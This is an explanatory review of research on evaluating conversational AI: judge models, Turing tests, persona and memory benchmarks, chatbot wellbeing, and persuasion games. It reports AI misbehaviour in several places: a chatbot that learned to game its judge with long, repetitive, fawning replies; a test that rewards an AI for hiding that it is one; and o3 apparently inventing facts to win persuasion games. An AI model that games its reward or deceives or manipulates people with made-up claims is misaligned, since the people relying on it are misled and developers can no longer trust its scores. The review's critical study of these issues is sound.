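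The researchers also tested the judges on 200 telephone calls in which people booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Choosing the shorter call correctly identified which agent had handled the task better 65.0% of the time. Most judges did no better, while human raters agreed with one another 84.2% of the time. The reversal makes sense because strangers who like each other keep talking, while someone changing a flight wants to finish quickly. A judge that has learned to favour long conversations could therefore do well on conversations between strangers and badly on these calls.

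Züfle and colleagues suggest adjusting each judge's score c to t(c) = a + b × c, where b is positive. They choose a and b using 32 conversations with human scores. This puts harsh and generous judges on the same scale, but it never changes the order in which a judge ranks conversations, so it can't correct a judge that ranks worse conversations above better ones.

### Training a chatbot to please a judge

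The modest figures for intention and style come from a study by Gandhi and colleagues, who wanted a judge for training as well as testing. With only 50 samples, a correlation of 0.35 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.57, so it is uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.5 was worse at judging style than meaning. The researchers still dropped intention and style. They trained a small model to continue everyday conversations, rewarding it when a judge found its reply close to the real one in meaning and completeness. To save money, they used another copy of the small model as the judge, after checking that its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5.

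The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the replies got worse. People compared 100 of them with real human replies, and the model won 36.5% of the comparisons before training and none after. It had learned to write long, repetitive and excessively polite messages, sometimes offering several possible replies in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues instead trained the model to make the real human replies more probable, it won up to 49.75% of comparisons, almost level with people.

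These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge might have prevented some of the damage. But the result is a good reason not to use the same judge for training and testing. A judge that is adequate for replies that weren't optimised for its scores can still give high scores to terrible ones once a model has learned its weaknesses.

### When both speakers are models

Transcripts leave out timing, which matters a great deal in speech. Kim and colleagues tested full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. They connected three open models, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, in every pairing and recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations. Both speakers could react freely, and the researchers scored both, whereas earlier tests had used recorded speech or an automated examiner on one side and scored only the other.

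The choice of model explained 74% of the variation in how often it cut in during a short pause, while the choice of partner explained 65% of the variation in whether it took its turn when the other speaker had finished. Small signs of attention, such as "mm-hm", depended partly on the pairing. PersonaPlex made far more of them with Raon than with any other partner. A tester who used only one partner could easily mistake the effects of the partner or the pairing for fixed traits of the model.

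The role-keeping test also shows why a reliable judge may still not measure good conversation. In some scenarios, one speaker kept changing the subject, for example by talking about an escaped dog while the other was supposed to be rescuing a sauce. Raon kept to its role in 83% of these conversations, compared with 68% of those with a cooperative partner. That is the right behaviour for the test, but in casual conversation the other person might find it rude. Kim and colleagues note that a model can keep to its role by ignoring what its partner says.

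### Seeming human

Alan Turing proposed the most famous test of human-likeness in 1950. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with students and paid online participants. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. The persona in the table was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

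| System | Told to adopt the persona | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | Yes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, so both models with the persona passed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises several recent Turing tests, including an earlier one by Jones and Bergen. It argues that a machine should never do better than 50%, because a perfect imitation of a person would be chosen exactly as often as a person. On that view, GPT-4.5's 73% is a sign that interrogators relied on misleading clues, and that the model fitted their idea of a human better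 than the humans did.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, by contrast, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the person. In Jones and Bergen's earlier study, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but each interrogator talked to only one partner and so had nobody to compare it with. The studies differed in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Test length may also matter, since a long conversation gives an interrogator more chances to notice a mistake. The published version of Jones and Bergen's newer study also includes 15-minute tests, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026.

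Even clearly passing a Turing test wouldn't show that a system is good at conversation. The interrogator is trying to identify the machine rather than enjoy the conversation, and someone who gives sulky two-word answers can seem entirely human. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turned the user's statements into questions and which hardly anyone would choose for a long chat. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona to imitate, although its instructions did not make it show any more interest in the other person.

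Human-likeness can include skills that make conversation better. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated private messaging in Chinese, where a system had to decide when to send a message, when to drop a draft because the other person had just written something, and how to end the chat without saying goodbye repeatedly. The best system without special training passed 32% of the test cases, and the best trained one passed 39%. People might not notice as much improvement, because a model judged the results and the training rewarded the same ten qualities that the test measured.

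In that test, a system that reveals it is an AI fails the case, however good the rest of the conversation is. The garden-centre assistant would therefore do better if it made up a story about a summer growing tomatoes than if it admitted that it has never had a garden.

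## Conversation suited to a particular person

Researchers use the word "personalisation" for three abilities: keeping a consistent character, remembering the user and adapting to the user. A system can be good at one and bad at the others. The garden-centre assistant needs the first if it claims to have spent a summer growing tomatoes, because the customer will notice if it says the next day that it hates them.

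Suppose the customer comes back in spring. In earlier chats they mentioned a dog and a bad knee, and now they ask what to plant by the back door.

| Reply | Keeps its character | Remembers the customer | Adapts to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After all those tomatoes, I've moved on to foxgloves. Try them." | Yes | No | No |
| "How are the dog and the knee? Foxgloves would look lovely there." | Not shown | Yes | No |
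| "Snapdragons in a raised bed. You won't have to kneel, and they're safe for dogs." | Not shown | Yes | Yes |

Foxgloves are poisonous to dogs, so the second reply refers to the dog but doesn't account for why it matters. Adapting to a person doesn't always require a long memory, since the customer might have mentioned the knee a minute earlier.

### PersonaChat

Early chatbots trained on many people's conversations had no stable character. To give them one, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, created PersonaChat, a collection of 10,907 conversations, in three stages:

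1. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each, on subjects such as diet, hobbies and family.
2. Other workers reworded each profile without reusing its main words. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".
3. Pairs of workers each received a random profile and chatted in character for six to eight turns each, trying to get to know each other.

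In an early trial, workers talked too much about themselves, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well. The software also rejected messages that copied the profile.

In the main test, a system reads the conversation so far and must pick the real next message from 20 candidates. The 19 wrong candidates come from other conversations, and random guessing would score 5%.

| | No profile | Speaker's profile | Reworded profile |
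|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching program | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Trained memory network | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

The word-matching program nearly doubled its score when it had the profile, because the right message often repeated words from the profile. This gain disappeared with the reworded profile, so a system could do well on the original test by favouring messages that shared the most words with its profile. The memory network still gained 3.6 points with the reworded profile, so it had also learned something about meaning.

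PersonaChat tests a system's own character much more than its adaptation to someone else. When the word-matching program received the other speaker's profile instead of its own, its score fell to 18.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because most speakers talked about themselves.

People also chatted with the systems and rated them out of 5. For the best model that chose its replies from existing messages, adding a profile changed the consistency rating from 3.36 to 3.44 and the engagement rating from 3.88 to 3.50. The paper concludes that profiles made the models more consistent but not more engaging. Each version had 100 conversations and the ratings varied widely, so the gain in consistency could easily be due to chance. The drop in engagement probably wasn't, though a model that wrote its own replies showed almost no drop. The clearest benefit was that people could pick out the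 model's profile from a choice of two 81% of the time, compared with 59% when the model had no profile.

### A consistency score that rewards recitation

Many later studies measure character with the C score, which Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*. For a reply u and a profile with sentences p₁ to pₘ,

C(u) = NLI(u, p₁) + NLI(u, p₂) + … + NLI(u, pₘ)

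where NLI (natural language inference) is 1 if the reply implies the profile sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise. A trained classifier makes these decisions.

Suppose the assistant's profile says that it has a dog, grows tomatoes, used to be a nurse and loves the sea. The reply "I have a dog" scores 1. "I have a dog, I grow tomatoes, I used to be a nurse and I hate the sea" scores 2, even though it contradicts the profile about the sea. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) gives a similar example and therefore reports contradictions separately. A kind reply to a customer whose dog has died would score 0 if it didn't mention anything from the profile.

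The C score worked reasonably well in 2019, when models mostly ignored their profiles. Human replies averaged 0.33, while replies from a model given the profile averaged 0.07, and human raters also judged the human replies much more consistent. Newer models tend to overuse their profiles instead.

In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 to make more use of its profile. Its C score rose from 0.611 to 0.909, and human ratings of its consistency rose from 2.28 to 2.82 out of 3. Ratings of its replies' coherence stayed at 2.49.

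In one example, the other speaker had mentioned living in Florida and having a dog since becoming a veterinarian. The trained model replied that it loved Florida and had a dog named Pedro, then asked whether the speaker had any pets. The reply earned a point for staying in character because Pedro was in the model's profile, even though the speaker had already mentioned a dog. Both human raters gave the reply full marks.

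*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested models at moments in PersonaChat when the other speaker's topic had nothing to do with the profile, so the best reply would usually leave the profile out. Across four models, including GPT-4.1, the average C score was 0.112 with no profile, 0.517 with one irrelevant fact and 0.919 with the whole profile. The models used whatever facts they were given, and doing so raised their scores.

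Shin and colleagues propose a measure that compares the topics of a reply with those of the message it answers. It averages the scores separately for moments when the profile is relevant (a) and moments when it isn't (b), then combines the two averages as 2ab / (a + b). A chatbot that never mentioned its profile might score a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which gives 0.18 under this formula, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. Because the measure compares topics, it can miss replies that are on topic but contradict the profile, such as a vegetarian character recommending a steakhouse in a conversation about food.

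Evasion is another way to look consistent, since a chatbot that answers every question with "I'd rather not say" never contradicts itself. *PICon* (2026) therefore also scores how often the chatbot gives a real answer.

### Remembering across sessions

PersonaChat's speakers meet only once, but a regular user expects an assistant to remember earlier conversations. LongMemEval, a widely used test of this kind of memory, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. According to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), one version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the other has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

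The test scatters facts through these sessions and asks about them later. For example, if a user mentions driving a small car in session 4 and says in session 31 that they have swapped it for a van, the correct answer to a final question about what they drive is the van. Other questions require the system to combine information from several sessions, work out when something happened, or say that the user never told it. *MemLens* (2026), which includes images as well as text, has questions in which a fact about the user changes four times and only the last version is correct.

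*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published LongMemEval scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems, but the systems are hard to rank because the underlying models and versions of the test also differ. Personalised replies have very little effect on the total score. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) counts 78 questions about updated facts but only 30 that require the system to use a preference in its reply, so a system that failed all 30 could still score 94%.

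*ATANT v1.1* (2026), which promotes a rival test, objects that LongMemEval puts the whole history into a single prompt, so the system never has to carry a fact from one session to the next. This objection is fair for a model that reads the full history just before answering, but weaker for the memory systems in *Beyond Recall*, which first process the history and then must retrieve the right facts from what they stored.

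### Knowing when to mention a fact

A question such as "What do I drive?" makes it obvious which fact is needed and that the user wants to hear it, but in ordinary conversation the system has to judge both. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes three levels of relevance. If a user likes Sichuan food, the assistant should ignore that preference when they ask about the weather, but it may be worth mentioning when they are ordering dinner. If the user is vegetarian, the assistant must take that into account whenever it orders food for them.

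Memory can also distort answers that should be the same for everyone. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant bends a factual answer towards a user's stored beliefs, such as their politics. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about things that never happened. In one, a user asks whether the assistant remembers hearing about their studies in Germany. The assistant has no such memory and should politely correct them. *MemOps* (2026) tests whether an assistant forgets something when the user wants it to.

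*PersonaMem-v3*, by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and other institutions, is the broadest of these tests. It uses records of more than a million real interactions to simulate users' activity across six services, including Instagram, a chatbot and a calendar. The test penalises an assistant for bringing up an interest too often, revealing something sensitive, adding personal details to a request that doesn't need them, or flattering the user's views.

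Jiang and colleagues found that adding a memory system made some models over-personalise more and others less. This is good evidence that developers can't infer from a high recall score whether an assistant will use its memories tactfully. It is weaker evidence about what real users would find intrusive, because GPT-5.5 wrote the users' personalities and much of their history.

### Adding stories to a profile

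A five-sentence profile says little about a character, so a system called LAPDOG searches a collection of short stories for material that fits the profile and uses it in replies. Its developers reported that it outperformed a version without stories, as measured by how many words the replies shared with human ones. In March 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* re-examined that result.

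Some of the stories contradicted the profile. For a third-grade character who loved Disney World, LAPDOG retrieved a story about an adult who worked there. The original code had also dropped lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so the researchers retrained both versions on the full conversations and had two people and two language models rate replies in 20 dialogues.

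| Reply | Average human rating (1–5) | Average model rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| System without stories | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| LAPDOG | 2.45 | 2.40 |

The gap between the two systems was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the stories made replies worse. But it removes most of the reason to think the stories made replies better. The original evidence was word overlap with the correct reply, which can be high even when a reply contradicts it. In an example from the paper, "No, I love going to Disney World every year" scores about 89 out of 100 against a correct reply that is identical except that it begins with "Yes".

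Agreement between people and model judges was only moderate by the paper's own figures, though the paper reports it as very high. The average correlations between a person's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, and the ratings of the two people, one of whom was an author, correlated at 0.44. They rated only overall quality, so the result can't show that models are good at judging whether a reply fits a character.

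### A simulated user, a tested model and a judge

In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the persona to the user and test how well a model responds to that person. Each conversation involves three roles:

1. A simulated user receives a persona, a topic, an initial emotion and a goal to reach by the end. On each turn it writes a message and records what it wants and feels.
2. The tested model tries to identify the user's intentions and emotion. It then writes its reply using a separate prompt, so that the labelling task doesn't influence the reply.
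3. A judge scores the reply for empathy, fit with the persona and human-likeness, and decides at the end whether the model helped the user reach the goal.

The conversation lasts up to ten turns and stops early if the simulated user reports success twice in a row. Gong and colleagues ran 200 conversations with each of 17 models. The table shows some results for the harder of two sets of personas, which came from longer chats between users and assistants.

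| Model | Identified the user's underlying intention | Helped the user reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5% | 69.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 7.7% | 88.6% |

Seed-2.0-Lite was the worst of the 17 models at identifying what the user wanted, although it was among the best at helping them get it. There were only eight possible labels, so random guessing would have been right about 12.5% of the time. The model may have misunderstood the labels rather than the users.

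The design calls for models from different families to fill the three roles, because a model may favour its own style. In the main results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the judge, and it was also one of the 17 models tested, so it filled all three roles in its own test.

Gong and colleagues checked for bias by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge a few dozen of the conversations again. They report that scores fell but the models' ranking stayed the same, which is hard to accept given their own figures. With one set of personas, the first judge had given Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost equal empathy scores, at 73.4 and 73.8 out of 100. Under the new judge, Claude lost 61 points and Gemini gained about 10. Each change is based on only a handful of conversations, so this doesn't prove that the first judge favoured Gemini, but the empathy scores clearly depend on the judge.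 The enjoyment in the paper's title has so far been estimated only by language models, though Gong and colleagues plan to have people assess 200 conversations.

### Does any of this measure a relationship?

Existing tests mostly do not measure whether an AI can sustain a good relationship with a person. PersonaChat covers a few minutes between strangers. *Enjoy Your Talk* gives each user a goal and ends the conversation once they reach it, which suits a helpline better than a friendship. The memory tests span hundreds of sessions, but their participants cannot choose to stop coming back. Researchers have to follow real people over time to see whether they want the relationship to continue and whether it leaves them better off.

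In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants reported how lonely they were, how much they socialised with people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become excessive or harmful (problematic use).

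| Outcome | Scale | Engaging voice compared with text | People who used the chatbot more each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | −0.03 | Lonelier |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | No significant difference | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | −0.11 | More dependent |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | −0.04 | More problematic use |

The results in the third column slightly favour the chatbot with the engaging voice. The neutral voice also did slightly better than text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. The results in the last column are unfavourable, and the advantages of voice faded among people who talked for longer. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

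These results show why engagement is a poor measure of wellbeing. Across the whole study, the people who talked most tended to do worst. A developer who compared only the chatbots might conclude that more engagement is good for people, because participants used the engaging voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and its users did slightly better on three of the four outcomes.

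Neither comparison shows whether long conversations cause harm. Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to talk for longer. They allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. The figures for the engaging voice compare people who talked for the same amount of time. Since the voice made people talk for longer, this adjustment could hide some of its harm if longer use is harmful.

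Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could be due to the season or the holidays.

The study is also a limited test of relationships that people choose. Participants received $100 for completing it, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, just over the required five. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic, but not whether the chatbot kept a character or remembered the user. It is therefore unknown whether the skills measured by the other tests would have made these people less lonely.

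## Whether persuasion depends on understanding the listener

A persuader who knows about a listener's dog and bad knee would seem to have an advantage over one who doesn't. If a customer cares only about how fast a hedge grows, the garden centre's assistant won't sell them hornbeam by praising its price. This suggests an argument:

1. To persuade someone, you have to know what they believe and want.
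2. To know what they believe and want, you have to ask them or infer it.
3. So a good persuader has to be good at finding out about people.

If persuasion depends on understanding the listener, the AI models that out-persuaded debating champions must be very good at finding out about people, and researchers could use persuasion to test how well a model understands them. Developmental psychologists already do something similar when they ask children to pick the argument most likely to persuade a particular person.

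Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Most tests of it make the participant a spectator, who might have to predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Planning with theory of mind also requires working out how to change what someone thinks so that they act differently.

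### A game of telling and withholding

In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three attributes. In the AI policy scenario, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

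In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. Suppose the target likes development speed, safety and trust, so that each increase adds a point and each decrease subtracts one. Suppose also that the facts it already has give C one point and the others none. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, which leaves A with one point and C with none. But if the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, B gets two points and the target will choose it.

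| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The second row is a tie, and the programmed target used in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie. So telling the target one fact isn't enough, and telling it everything also fails. The right facts depend on the target's values, since a target that disliked fast development would see A's speed as a drawback.

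In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and could in principle win with a single message. In the other half, this information was hidden, so the persuader had to ask for it, judge when it had enough, and work out which facts to reveal.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

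(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

### A target that answers only what it is asked

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the most points. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human results came from 124 people who had played the same game for an earlier study.

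| | Games won | Questions per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, target's mind hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, target's mind hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, target's mind shown | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People, target's mind shown | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it was much better than people at choosing what to reveal, but it did no better than chance when it had to find them out. It asked almost five questions per game, so the problem was not simply a failure to ask. But it also disclosed more than twice as many facts as people did, and it couldn't take them back. In one published game, o3 revealed four facts in its first message and did not ask about the target's values until its fourth message.

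People did not benefit from seeing the target's mind. The difference between 29% and 22% could be chance, and the researchers had to collect the second set of games later because of an error. Still, the low figure suggests that many people struggled to work out which facts to reveal, even when they had all the information they needed. Some people won every game and others won none, so the 29% doesn't describe a typical player well.

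### Why did o3 fail?

Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. They acknowledge that other explanations also fit the results.

The target was unusually unhelpful. A person who wants to reach a decision usually mentions what matters to them, in line with Grice's maxims, but the program revealed this only when asked the right question. That may have put o3 at a particular disadvantage if it had learned mostly from conversations between cooperative people. The result is still informative because human players did better with the same target, but the 6% is a poor estimate of how often o3 would fail with an ordinary listener.

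Another explanation is weak planning. o3 may have understood that the target had its own values but been bad at the sequence of asking, waiting and then telling. An earlier model, OpenAI's o1-preview, provides some evidence for this. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave it several variants of the hidden game. Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% when it first saw an example of a well-played game, and to 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and telling. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help.

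Each variant had only 20 games, so the 80% win rate has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. The improvement is still large enough to suggest that o1-preview could use answers well once something made it seek them first, which counts against the idea that it had no usable model of the target. The non-reasoning models asked more questions in these variants but did not win more often, so asking was not enough for them.

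A persuader that always opened with "What do you know?" and "What do you like?" would turn the hidden game into the easier one, even if it didn't understand why the questions mattered. Neither winning nor losing would therefore prove whether a model can plan with theory of mind.

Errors in classifying messages are a less likely explanation. GPT-4o decided whether each message contained a question or a disclosure, and the target replied accordingly. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 3 of 17 questions and 8 of 34 disclosures, with one false alarm. Such errors could make a persuader lose some games. But o3 won 65% of games with the same classifier when it could see the target's mental state, and a persuader could repeat a question that the target ignored. The check combined messages from all the experiments, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o made more mistakes with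 o3's messages than with people's.

### People in the target's place

In the second experiment, people played the target. They received assigned values and incomplete facts, and could earn a dollar for making the best choice under those values. In the third experiment, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey before the game. The proposals were still invented, but a persuader could now win by changing what someone cared about.

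| | o3 won | People won | o3's questions per game | People's questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Assigned values, shown | 66% | 35% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Own values, hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Own values, shown | 94% | 54% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

o3's success rate in the hidden condition rose from 6% to 51%, although it had almost stopped asking questions. With assigned values, it even asked more when it could already see the answers. Human persuaders asked far fewer questions too. The paper concludes that o3 outperformed people in both experiments, but in the hidden conditions its lead was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The safer conclusion is that it was no longer worse than people.

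These results come from a minority of the games. In the second experiment, the researchers kept 184 of 413. They dropped 47 because nobody finished them and 182 because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, perhaps because the person had misunderstood the task. Losing more than half the games is a good reason for caution, but targets made their first choice before reading any messages, so the persuader couldn't have affected which games were dropped because of it.

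When the researchers restored those 182 games, o3's lead in the hidden condition became slightly clearer (p = 0.048, or 0.19 after correction for multiple tests). The exclusions therefore don't explain how o3 caught up with people, but they make the size of its lead very uncertain, because only 43 hidden games by o3 and 44 by human persuaders remained.

In the third experiment, o3's win rate rose from 43% to 94% (17 wins out of 18) when it could see the target's values. This improvement was significant in the main analysis, which kept only 146 of 422 games, but not when the researchers restored the excluded games (p = 0.13).

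### What moved the human targets

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the programmed target would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with assigned values, it would have accepted the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So most of the persuaders' wins with human targets in these games did not come from finding the two facts that the game required.

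Part of the difference comes from ties, since a person may agree to an equally good proposal to be obliging, while the program keeps its first choice. Judged by their assigned values, people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. In 61% of games they made the same choice, in 20% a different one that looked equally good, and in 19% one that was better once all the facts were counted.

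The published conversations suggest that a model can also persuade by making up details. In one hidden game about school lunches, a target with assigned values favoured proposal A. o3 replied that A's extra options would cause 15–20% food waste and cancel out the savings, and the target eventually chose B. The scenario didn't mention food waste. In a game about ocean energy, the human target asked most of the questions, and o3 answered with details about moorings, artificial reefs and a 2% share of revenue for restoring habitats, which it had apparently also made up.

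The programmed target ignored these invented facts, but a person had no way to check them. o3's success is therefore weaker evidence of social skill, and o3 may not have won by rhetoric alone. The few published conversations aren't enough to tell how many wins depended on invented facts. o3's messages were also more than twice as long as people's, which may have helped for the reasons found in the studies of opinion change.

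### Which premise fails

A persuader doesn't always need to know what a particular listener believes and wants. The model o3 won about half of its hidden games with role-playing targets, even though it asked less than one question every two games.

In principle, o3 could have inferred people's values without asking. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), simple classifiers that read a language model's internal states could detect a listener's personality from a conversation. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that o3 knew nothing about its listener. But if it had inferred the target's values and chosen its facts to match, those facts should have persuaded the programmed target far more often than 2% of the time. It could still have used what it inferred to choose its rhetoric, which the calculation doesn't measure.

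Mass persuasion is simpler evidence against the premise. The campaign video on tuition fees changed opinions although it couldn't gather any information about the person watching. Similarly, de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that language models in debates could sway both their opponents and the audience. The makers of a video may know a lot about voters in general, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing. But a persuader can have this general knowledge without being good at finding out about an individual listener, so it doesn't support the conclusion.

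The second premise still holds, most clearly for the programmed target, because a persuader who didn't ask about its values had almost no way to learn them. The premise matters less with human targets, since people often volunteer their views and the persuader only has to draw the right inference from them.

A weaker version of the first premise, that knowing about a listener helps, may also be true, though having that knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee being able to use it. For o3, the benefit was very large with the programmed target and uncertain with people. For human persuaders, it was never statistically significant. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found something similar in one-to-one debates, where giving human debaters personal information about their opponent made them, if anything, slightly less persuasive (p = 0.38).

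Understanding may matter more with some listeners than others. Moore and colleagues expect people to have an advantage over models like o3 when the listener thinks carefully about each argument instead of relying on cues such as how confident or detailed it sounds. Their programmed target is an extreme example of a careful listener, but they have not yet tested the idea on careful and careless people.

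### Have later models learned to ask?

These experiments used the April 2025 version of o3, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the hidden game with a newer model. The 6% should therefore not be applied to the flagship models of autumn 2026. Later studies cover parts of the task.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use actions to give characters particular beliefs. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. This is good evidence that some newer models can plan several steps ahead about what others will believe. It doesn't show that they would ask the right questions,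 because the characters obeyed every instruction and had no hidden values to discover.

In their study of simulated listeners, Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5 could change people's views about decisions in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Ready-made arguments should be less useful for such decisions than for familiar policy questions, but the reported results don't show how much GPT-5 relied on learning about each person.

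*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about asking listeners questions. In the study, persuaders talked to simulated listeners who each had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. A small model trained on this task asked an open question about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its first messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for commitment. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern without special training.

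The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for Claude. But the researchers designed the listeners so that different kinds of resistance called for different approaches. The training also rewarded the persuader when the listener became more likely to answer "yes" to three questions, including whether the persuader understood its worries. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to ask questions when doing so helps, but it doesn't establish whether this would help persuade real people.

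Feeling understood was not enough to persuade even these listeners. On a scale from −1 (certainly "no") to 1 (certainly "yes"), the untrained version of the model raised the answer about understanding to around 0.3. The answers about whether it was persuasive and whether the listener had become more open to the proposal stayed below zero throughout.

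## One social skill or several

In the game MindGames, o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, which suggests that persuasion and elicitation can be separate skills. But this result comes from one model in one game. A stronger test would score the same conversations on several skills and check whether the scores rise and fall together.

### Seven scores for one conversation

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, built a widely used test of this kind. Two participants, who may be people or language models, play invented characters:

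1. The software picks one of 90 scenarios and two of 40 characters who fit it. One character might be selling an antique chair that the other wants. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.
2. Each participant reads the scenario, their own profile and a private goal, such as buying the chair for $80 or selling it for $90. Friends, relatives and partners also see each other's profiles, apart from the secrets, while strangers see nothing.
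3. They take turns to speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave. The encounter ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns.
4. A judge scores each participant on seven dimensions.

GPT-4 acted as the judge. To check its scores, the researchers had online workers rate 200 encounters. The last two columns show how closely GPT-4's scores correlated with the workers' average.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Correlation when a model played | Correlation when a person played |
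|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Reaching the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Gaining or losing money or goods | 0.62 | 0.34 |
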